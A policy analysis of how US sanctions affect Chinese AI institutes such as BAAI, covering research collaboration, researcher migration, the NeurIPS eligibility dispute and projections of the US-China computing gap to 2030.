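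## Researchers: collaboration, recruitment and departures

American scientists may also stop writing papers with a sanctioned institute's staff, and its own researchers may leave for employers with better computers. But sanctions could help it recruit if they keep people in China who would otherwise have gone abroad. Chinese scientists have lost some of their American partners because of American policy since 2018, and that policy has probably lowered the quality of their work. An effect of putting an institute on the sanctions list is much harder to find. AI institutes compete for staff mainly with Chinese companies.

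### Seven listed universities

The most direct evidence comes from universities. In a conference poster, *The impact of economic sanctions on China-U.S. scientific collaboration*, Lu and Xiao (2025) examined the "Seven Sons of National Defense", civilian universities with close ties to the defence industry, all on the Entity List. They collected 361,573 papers from the Web of Science, a database of journal articles, and excluded those with a single author. They grouped the rest by the countries of the lead author and co-authors, and counted the papers in each group by year.

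Joint papers with Americans grew from 2007 to 2019 and then fell sharply, whichever side led the work. Papers with other Chinese institutions, and with countries such as France and Russia, kept growing until 2023. Lu and Xiao attribute the drop more to the sanctions than to the pandemic, because the universities kept working with other partners. But the pandemic disrupted travel between China and the United States for an unusually long time. In late 2025, daily flights were still below 30 percent of their pre-pandemic number, according to Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025).

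The poster has no comparison group of unlisted universities, and Lu and Xiao write that they have not yet measured a causal effect. The universities' other partnerships had been growing for more than a decade, so their continued growth is weak evidence that they replaced the American ones. The poster's count of 203,112 papers that the seven universities led with American partners also looks wrong, because it would be four-fifths of all the papers they led.

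Timing is a bigger problem. Scientists often publish a paper a year or more after they start working together, so a fall right after 2019 probably reflects partnerships that broke up or never began in 2018 or 2019. Lu and Xiao date the listing of two universities in Harbin to May 2019, which seems to be a year too early, and say that all seven were on the list by the end of 2020. But one of the seven, Northwestern Polytechnical University, has been on it since 2001, and for twelve of those years the group's joint papers with Americans kept rising. Either something other than listing changed around 2019, or American universities had paid little attention to the list until then.

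### Investigations and visas

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to combat economic espionage. About 90 percent of the people prosecuted under it were scholars of Chinese origin, and only about a quarter of the cases ended in convictions, according to T-invariant's *New “Undesirables”*.

*Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023) uses the programme to test how much Chinese scientists depend on American partners. It compares researchers in China who worked unusually often with Americans and never with Europeans between 2008 and 2012 with researchers who did the reverse. It weights the two groups so that their earlier publication records match, then follows both until 2021.

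After the programme began, the scientists with American ties published slightly fewer papers than the comparison group. The quality of their work fell more than the quantity. Other scientists cited their papers less, they published less in the top 5 percent of journals, and their new co-authors were less distinguished. The declines were largest among the most productive scientists and those in fields that Americans dominated. The result resembles the fall in patents among listed companies that had worked with American inventors.

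Visa problems, pandemic travel bans and the listing of universities also strained American ties in those years, probably more than European ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the China Initiative.

Papers co-written with Americans never made up more than about 3.5 percent of Chinese publications, but they mattered out of proportion to their number. China's share of the world's most cited 1 percent of papers has surged, but the rise is much smaller without papers that had an American co-author and papers by authors who had worked in American universities.

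*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) starts in 2016, when US-China relations began to worsen. By 2019, ethnically Chinese students had become 15 percent less likely than other students to begin a doctorate in the United States, relative to before, and those who did were 4 percent less likely to stay afterwards. The same happened with ethnically Chinese students from other countries, so formal rules on China can't be the whole reason. A hostile atmosphere probably put people off too.

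American scientists have had their own reasons to be careful about working with Chinese colleagues. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, matched 6,926 scientists in the United States who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 who had worked only with other countries. After 2019 the first group received 17.5 percent less federal research money a year than the second. By the end of 2021, 8 percent of the first group had stopped publishing, compared with 5 percent of the second, and the losses were concentrated in fields such as engineering and computing. An American computer scientist could reasonably conclude that any Chinese co-author is a risk, even if Washington has not listed the co-author's employer.

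### The Pentagon's separate list

The Entity List does not restrict joint papers, but a separate Pentagon list discourages them. Section 1286 of the 2019 defence act requires the Pentagon to name foreign institutions that it considers a threat to American research.

Since October 2025 the Pentagon may not fund fundamental research at an American university if the work involves a listed institution or uses its equipment, according to *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Researchers must disclose their ties to listed institutions, and the department warns that working with even one person from such an institution may count against them when they apply for federal funding. The list does not restrict exports, and an American without Pentagon funding may still legally work with anyone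 on it.

The Pentagon's 1286 list began mainly with military academies and the seven universities in Lu and Xiao's study. In June 2025 the Pentagon added civilian universities, including Chongqing University and Dalian University of Technology, according to UC Irvine's *Institutions added to the 1286 list* (2025). In July 2026 it added three of China's most prominent universities, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Shandong, according to the research firm Kharon. Of the 130 institutions now on the list, 88 are in mainland China, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’*.

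The Pentagon's list differs from the Commerce Department's. It includes the Institute of Computing Technology, but not BAAI, Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shanghai AI Laboratory or Zhejiang Lab. (The Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences, which is on the list, is separate from BAAI.) It is unclear whether the list covers the Institute of Automation, because the entry is for the Chinese Academy of Sciences "and select affiliates" and the institute is not among those named. So a professor with a Pentagon grant may write a paper with a researcher at BAAI, which is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, but could lose the grant by writing one with a researcher at Fudan.

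Universities probably won't make such fine distinctions. The University of Illinois tells its staff to use "extreme caution" before even informal collaboration with a listed institution. On 17 August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 American institutions to review their ties immediately, according to ClearanceJobs (2026). Denis Simon of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, told T-invariant that universities may also pull back from Chinese institutes that are not on the list. BAAI could still be added to the list, since Congress is pressing for changes. The chairman of the House committee on China asked for another update in October (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar Calls for Pentagon to Update Its List of PLA-Linked Institutions*, 2026).

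### Four days at NeurIPS

The Entity List nearly kept institutes out of NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference. On 23 March 2026 the organisers published a handbook that tied submissions to compliance with US sanctions, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The news story *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* reports that the handbook linked to a database that included the Entity List. Read literally, the handbook shut out BAAI and Huawei.

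Two days later the China Computer Federation told researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or help the conference. The organisers withdrew the rule on 27 March, as Baptista reported for Reuters, and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers. The conference's current policy, *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only Specially Designated Nationals, who are on a Treasury list separate from the Entity List. Organisations that are only on the Entity List may submit papers as before.

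The dispute continued after the rule ended. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that Chinese professional bodies cancelled travel funding for scientists who wanted to attend the conference, and that some Chinese scientists refused to help with reviewing. If fewer Chinese researchers attend this December, the Chinese decision to cancel travel funding will be part of the reason.

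### Where Chinese AI researchers work

Few of the Chinese researchers already established in the United States have left. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 who had published at NeurIPS in 2019 and were then at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still in the country, 10 had moved to China and 3 had gone elsewhere. Of the 10 in China, two had founded start-ups, two had senior jobs at technology giants and five were professors at leading universities. That leaves at most one whose main job could be at a state AI institute, though the professors may hold second posts at one.

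Other figures suggest a larger return to China. According to The Economist, 12 percent of Chinese researchers at NeurIPS with a foreign graduate degree were back in China in 2019, and 28 percent were by 2025. The two results are compatible because The Economist's figure covers a new set of authors each year and includes people who went home as soon as they graduated, while Sheehan and Zhuang followed one group who were already doing research in America.

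China also produces a larger share of the field's researchers than it used to. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that half of those presenting at NeurIPS in 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29 percent in 2019. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas*, which draws on the public profiles of 10,969 researchers, finds that 79 percent of people with an AI doctorate from a Chinese university now work in China.

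The same data suggest that researchers who do their doctorates abroad tend to return seven to ten years after graduating, so someone who came home in 2025 probably graduated between 2015 and 2018. BAAI's listing in March 2025 can hardly have affected these figures yet.

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, draws on both researchers who have stayed in China and researchers with American experience. In an update for the Hoover Institution (2026), Johnston and Zegart traced the careers of 271 of the 356 people who wrote its seven main papers. Of these, 53.5 percent had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Eighty had spent time at American ones, and most of those 80 are now in China. This contradicts Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech*, which describes the team behind DeepSeek's January 2025 model as educated entirely in China.

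### Beijing's limits on travel

Beijing also restricts who may leave. It had long limited foreign travel by university researchers, nuclear scientists and staff of state companies, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). Since early 2026 it has applied similar limits to leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in September officials began telling some founders and executives that their spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips. Officials had grown more anxious about losing people after Meta bought the Chinese AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing later forced Meta to undo.

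General exit rules followed on 15 September, and Beijing can now stop citizens from leaving if it decides they endanger "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore says only actual cases will show outsiders how broadly Beijing interprets those words.

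From 2026 onwards, the number of AI specialists who stay in China is poor evidence about the effect of American sanctions, because some of them aren't free to leave. The change affects state researchers less, since many already needed permission to leave. If anything, it removes an advantage private companies had in recruiting people who like to travel. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious specialists may now leave early in their careers, before officials take an interest in them.

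### Why someone might leave a state institute

American visa rules and investigations give a researcher in Beijing a reason to stay in China, but not to leave BAAI for Alibaba. A higher salary or more computing power gives them a reason to change employers. Listing BAAI could have some of both effects, so each cause should produce a different pattern of moves.

| Cause | What one would expect to see | Best evidence so far |
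|---|---|---|
| Listing of the employer | Researchers leave listed institutes faster than unlisted ones, and some move to unlisted institutes | Lu and Xiao, on joint papers only and with no comparison group |
| US visas and investigations | Fewer people go to the United States and joint papers fall, whoever the employer is | Aghion and colleagues; Flynn and colleagues, both with comparison groups |
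| Pull of private companies | Researchers leave listed and unlisted institutes alike for companies | Individual careers, with no comparison group |

This evidence isolates only one effect reasonably well, that of American policy as a whole. The evidence that private companies attract researchers is circumstantial but strong. According to the Bloomberg story, much of China's elite AI talent has emerged since ChatGPT appeared, mostly at technology giants and private start-ups. Chinese companies can also hire from the leading American laboratories. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist.

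Computing power is part of what companies offer researchers. If the listing drives people out of BAAI, it probably does so mainly by making the institute's computers worse, though richer companies would have better ones even without the listing.

Institute researchers were also moving into business long before the listing. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led BAAI's work on Wu Dao, helped found Zhipu in 2019. The US government listed Zhipu two months before BAAI, so anyone who moves between them still works for a listed employer.

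One could apply Johnston and Zegart's method to BAAI by tracing the authors of its papers from before March 2025 and doing the same for Shanghai AI Laboratory. In an invented example, BAAI loses 12 percent of its researchers in the year before the listing and 20 percent in the year after, while Shanghai goes from 11 to 16 percent. The difference-in-differences estimate of the listing's effect would then be:

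(20 − 12) − (16 − 11) = 3 percentage points

Even those 3 points could be chance. If each institute had 200 researchers, they would represent six people, and the margin of error would be about 10 points either way. Comparing two institutes could therefore detect an exodus but not a modest loss. Data on where people went would be more informative, since private salaries wouldn't easily explain a move from BAAI to Shanghai AI Laboratory.

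### Whether isolation helps or hurts

The figures only partly support those who expect isolation to concentrate talent in China because a scientist who can't go to America will do the same work at home. More researchers are returning and many more start out in China, but the growth of Chinese companies and universities could explain both. Flynn and colleagues, who used a comparison group, found that the students who avoided American doctorates became more likely to go to other English-speaking countries, so China did not necessarily gain the students the United States lost.

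DeepSeek offers little support either. The share of its researchers who had spent their whole careers in China fell from 55.2 to 53.5 percent in a year as the team grew. Its researchers with American experience are the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. This may be partly because American universities admit the strongest applicants, but it doesn't suggest that a laboratory gains by having fewer researchers with that experience.

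Others expect isolation to cut researchers off from new ideas. The two best studies seem to disagree about whether this has hurt researchers' work. Aghion and colleagues found that scientists with American ties did worse work after 2018. Flynn and colleagues found that the share of references in Chinese papers to recent American papers fell by 10 to 12 percent, but that scientists in China who had relied heavily on American research published as much as those who had relied on British research.

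Part of the explanation is that Flynn and colleagues counted papers, while Aghion and colleagues found a loss mostly in quality. The studies also cover different kinds of contact. Anyone can still read a published American paper, but a co-author passes on methods, criticism and introductions that never appear in print. On this reading, losing partners hurts an institute more than any difficulty in following the literature, and BAAI's loss depends on how many close American partners it had.

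Averages across all the sciences may not hold for AI. Much of the field publishes its papers and models openly, which helps an isolated laboratory keep up, and BAAI has continued to produce good models in its chosen fields. But the leading American companies publish little about how they train their best systems, and much of that knowledge spreads only when people change jobs. Yao took his knowledge from OpenAI to Tencent rather than to a state institute.

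## Projections of the computing gap to 2030

The computing power available to a Chinese laboratory in 2030 will depend on how strictly Washington enforces its chip controls and how many chips China can make. In December 2026, Rhodium Group, a research firm, combined two scenarios for each factor and projected an American lead in computing power of 3 to 17 times in 2030. These figures cover all of China, so they reflect the country-wide chip controls and can't isolate the added effect of sanctioning an individual institute.

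### How analysts build a projection

To calculate the computing gap, analysts estimate the number of chips working inside China, add those that Chinese companies rent abroad, and divide the American total by the sum.

- chips in China = last year's chips − retired chips + domestic output + legal imports + smuggled chips
- compute available to China = chips in China + chips rented abroad

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, uses this method and converts every chip into H100-equivalents.

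Some of the inputs are close to guesses. For chips rented abroad, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents and an upper bound of 9 million. The true number is probably near the bottom of that range, and ChinaTalk's analysts estimated about 1 million. If the United States has 23 million H100-equivalents and there are 2.3 million inside China, the United States has 7.7 times as much computing power as China using the low figure for rented chips, but only 2 times as much using the high one.

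Assumptions about legal imports can matter just as much. In October 2025 the Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if no chips were exported or smuggled to China. It estimated that the ratio would fall below 4 if Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a weaker version of Nvidia's newest chips. Both ratios count only chips added in one year, so they change more with these assumptions than a ratio of total installed computing power would.

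Data centres' electricity capacity provides a rough check on estimates of the computing gap. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts it at more than 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States, a ratio of about 2.3. The computing gap is much wider, partly because many data centres run ordinary servers and partly because Chinese accelerators do less computing per watt. Even the electricity figures are uncertain, since published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

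### Rhodium's scenarios

Rhodium compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. In its transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese firms rent American compute but channels the business through large American cloud companies. In its enforcement scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, crack down on smuggling and withdraw the licences for Nvidia's H200. Rhodium models each scenario with both slow and fast growth in Chinese chip production.

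| Scenario | American lead in 2027 | 2030, slow chip growth | 2030, fast chip growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Enforcement doubles the lead in 2027, from 6 times to 12. (The 6 is probably the lead if Washington changed nothing. Rhodium thinks any coherent policy has to stop smuggling and unregulated renting, which may be why even the transactional scenario reaches 7.)

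Rhodium thinks Washington will most likely drift between the two scenarios, partly because it fears Chinese retaliation and partly because the influence of technology executives in the White House rises and falls.

Enforcement opens a large computing gap early, before Chinese chip factories have had time to respond. By 2030, the lead could have grown to 17 times or shrunk to 5 times, depending mostly on how those factories respond.

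The United States could also end up with a fivefold lead if it lets Chinese firms rent American computing power while Chinese chipmakers struggle. In that case, American companies would own much of the computing power that Chinese firms use, and Washington could order those companies to switch it off. Opponents of tighter controls are betting that this dependence would give the United States leverage.

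### If enforcement itself speeds up Chinese chipmaking

Rhodium treats strict US enforcement and fast Chinese chip growth as separate questions, whereas people who say that sanctions build Chinese industry think enforcement helps cause the growth. Rhodium's ratios suggest that it added about the same number of Chinese chips for fast growth under either US policy. If American computing power in 2030 is 100 in every case, China has 20 in the transactional scenario without fast chip growth and 33 with it. Under enforcement, China has 6 without fast growth and 20 with it. Fast growth therefore adds about 13 in the transactional scenario and 14 under enforcement, though the close match may be partly luck because Rhodium rounds its ratios.

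In a hypothetical case, Chinese production would grow slowly under the transactional approach, giving a fivefold lead in 2030, whereas enforcement would push production part of the way from Rhodium's slow case towards its fast one.

| How far enforcement pushes chip growth | China's compute in 2030 (US = 100) | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.9 | 17 times |
| A quarter of the way | 9.4 | 10.6 times |
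| Half of the way | 12.9 | 7.7 times |
| All the way | 20 | 5 times |

Even a modest stimulus to Chinese chip production removes much of the US lead. But enforcement still leaves the United States better off in 2030 than the transactional approach does, unless it pushes Chinese production all the way to the fast case. Sanctions could therefore stimulate Chinese chipmaking and still leave a wider gap in 2030.

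In the enforcement case, the US lead falls from 12 times to 5 in three years, which requires China's computing power to grow about 34 percent a year relative to America's. In the transactional case, the lead falls from 7 times to 5, which requires only 12 percent a year. If those rates continued, which is very uncertain, China would draw level about five and a half years after 2030 in the enforcement case and 14 years after in the transactional one. So if enforcement did cause the faster growth, it would give the United States a larger lead until 2030 and a smaller one afterwards, as in the crossing-time model.

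A stimulus that strong seems unlikely. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so extra customers won't let it make more chips until its suppliers expand. Beijing is also creating demand itself. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes a draft five-year plan for a national network of data centres that would run on 80 percent domestic technology. If Beijing carries it out, Chinese chipmakers will have those orders even if Washington relaxes its controls.

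Epoch AI's breakdown of the gap helps show what more orders could achieve. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia would produce about 200 times as much computing power in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028. Nvidia has more memory to put in its chips, and it gets more computing out of each gigabyte, so the two advantages multiply:

- 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 197
- 2028: 11 × 9 = 99

Money and guaranteed orders can help Chinese firms make more memory, though Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink anyway. The gap in computing power per gigabyte of memory is projected to more than triple in two years, because it depends on the quality of the processors and Chinese factories can't buy the machines they need to make much better ones.

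Some evidence, though, suggests that US restrictions could speed up China's own chips. Analysts told Kok and colleagues that the November 2026 rule would turn domestic chips from a back-up plan into a priority for Chinese companies. Heavier use should also improve the software for Huawei's chips, an improvement that a count of H100-equivalents would not include.

### Losing rented chips

Much of the gap in the early years depends on how much compute Chinese firms can rent in overseas data centres. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress projected that this supply would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027. That increase of about 1.8 million is twice Huawei's output for 2026. If the rule stopped all of that growth, Chinese chipmakers could not make up the loss even by doubling their production.

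The actual loss will probably be smaller, because the US government may license some rentals and some customers will get around the rule. Developers also might not have finished all those data centres on time.

Benjamin Ho of Maybank told Kok and colleagues that new Chinese models will probably come out much more slowly, and that start-ups such as Moonshot AI are the most vulnerable.

If losing its rented chips doubled the time between a laboratory's major releases from six months to a year, its average lag behind the leading models would grow by about three months, not double. This is because the laboratory's newest model would be six months old on average, instead of three. The lag would grow by more if each new model were also weaker than it would have been with the rented chips.

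In an essay for Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang estimates that American laboratories already lead their Chinese counterparts by six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a gap of up to nine months, which matches the top of Wang's range. Ahmed blames both chips and American companies' efforts to stop distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. If those efforts succeed, Chinese laboratories would lose a cheap way to keep up.

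A large gap in chips can produce a smaller gap in research speed. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart but does research only about 1.9 times as fast. Extra chips don't help when one experiment has to wait for the results of another. In Parrack's estimates, the advantage in research speed is close to the square root of the advantage in compute. If the same relationship held for Rhodium's national ratios, raising the American compute lead from 5 times to 17 times would raise the American advantage in research speed from about 2.2 times to 4.1 times.

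### Forecasts of Chinese chip output

The analyst firm Futurum is more optimistic about Chinese chips than Epoch AI. Futurum's *Escape Velocity*, published in July 2026, puts Chinese memory one product cycle behind the leaders, because CXMT is now shipping the equivalent of what South Korea's SK Hynix shipped in volume in 2024. Epoch AI puts it two generations behind. Futurum thinks China will have a natural chance to catch up when the memory industry moves to its next generation in 2028. Both agree that memory currently limits Huawei's output more than processor dies do.

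Epoch AI has also worked out an optimistic case in which China expands its production of high-bandwidth memory 18-fold in four years. Huawei could then make roughly 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 14 to 20 times its 2026 output. That would still be at most 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

Huawei's output would have to double every year to get there, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia's to grow about that fast between 2026 and 2028. As the crossing-time model implies, Huawei can't catch up if both companies' output grows at the same rate.

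Earlier forecasts of Huawei's output have been wrong in both directions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from December 2025, included a "very aggressive" case in which Huawei made 2 million accelerators in 2026, with a combined computing power equal to 4 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI later estimated 1.5 million chips, but almost the same share of Nvidia's computing power.

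The Institute for Progress's forecast was too low. It expected Chinese production in 2026 to reach 1 to 2 percent of American production. David Feith quotes the institute's forecast for Huawei as 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents. At about 2.5 H100s to each B300, Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei is about 350,000 B300-equivalents, more than twice the top of that range. The size of the error depends on the conversion rate, and Epoch AI's figure is itself an estimate.

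Huawei designed the Ascend 950PR around its shortage of fast memory, and this one chip provides computing power equal to about four-fifths of the excess. This modestly supports the view that shortages make Chinese engineers inventive, though the 950PR is less useful than its peak speed suggests.

Forecasters also have to predict what Beijing will do. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Washington relaxed its rules in January 2026, but Beijing then withheld approval for about 600,000 of the chips. Rhodium's transactional scenario could also prove wrong if Beijing discourages companies from renting American compute.

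### One institute's share

The American lead in compute is smaller between leading laboratories than between the two countries. Parrack puts it at 9 times nationally but only 3.5 times between one leading laboratory and its Chinese counterpart. *Why America Wins*, an account of one possible future by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a narrower gap. In it, China has 15 percent of the world's compute and concentrates 10 percent of the world total in a single national project. The leading American company has 15 to 20 percent of the world total, which gives the American project only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one.

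Being listed could matter more to BAAI in the transactional scenario than under strict enforcement. In the transactional scenario, unlisted institutes might be able to rent computing power from American cloud companies, but those companies could refuse to serve BAAI or fail to get permission to do so. Under strict enforcement, listed and unlisted institutes would both depend mainly on Chinese chips, and on the officials and companies that allocate them.

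An institute can need only a tiny share of China's computing power. If Chinese companies have about 3.3 million H100-equivalents, as the estimates of rented compute imply, a project like Emu3.5, at 450 H100s, would use about 1/7,000 of the total. If enforcement halved the total, the share would be about 1/3,700. Beijing could provide that much to BAAI in either case if it chose to.

The national shortage would affect an institute with larger ambitions much more. If BAAI wanted 100,000 Ascend 950s to train a leading language model, it would need more than three weeks of Huawei's chip production, and Beijing would have to make companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance wait for chips.
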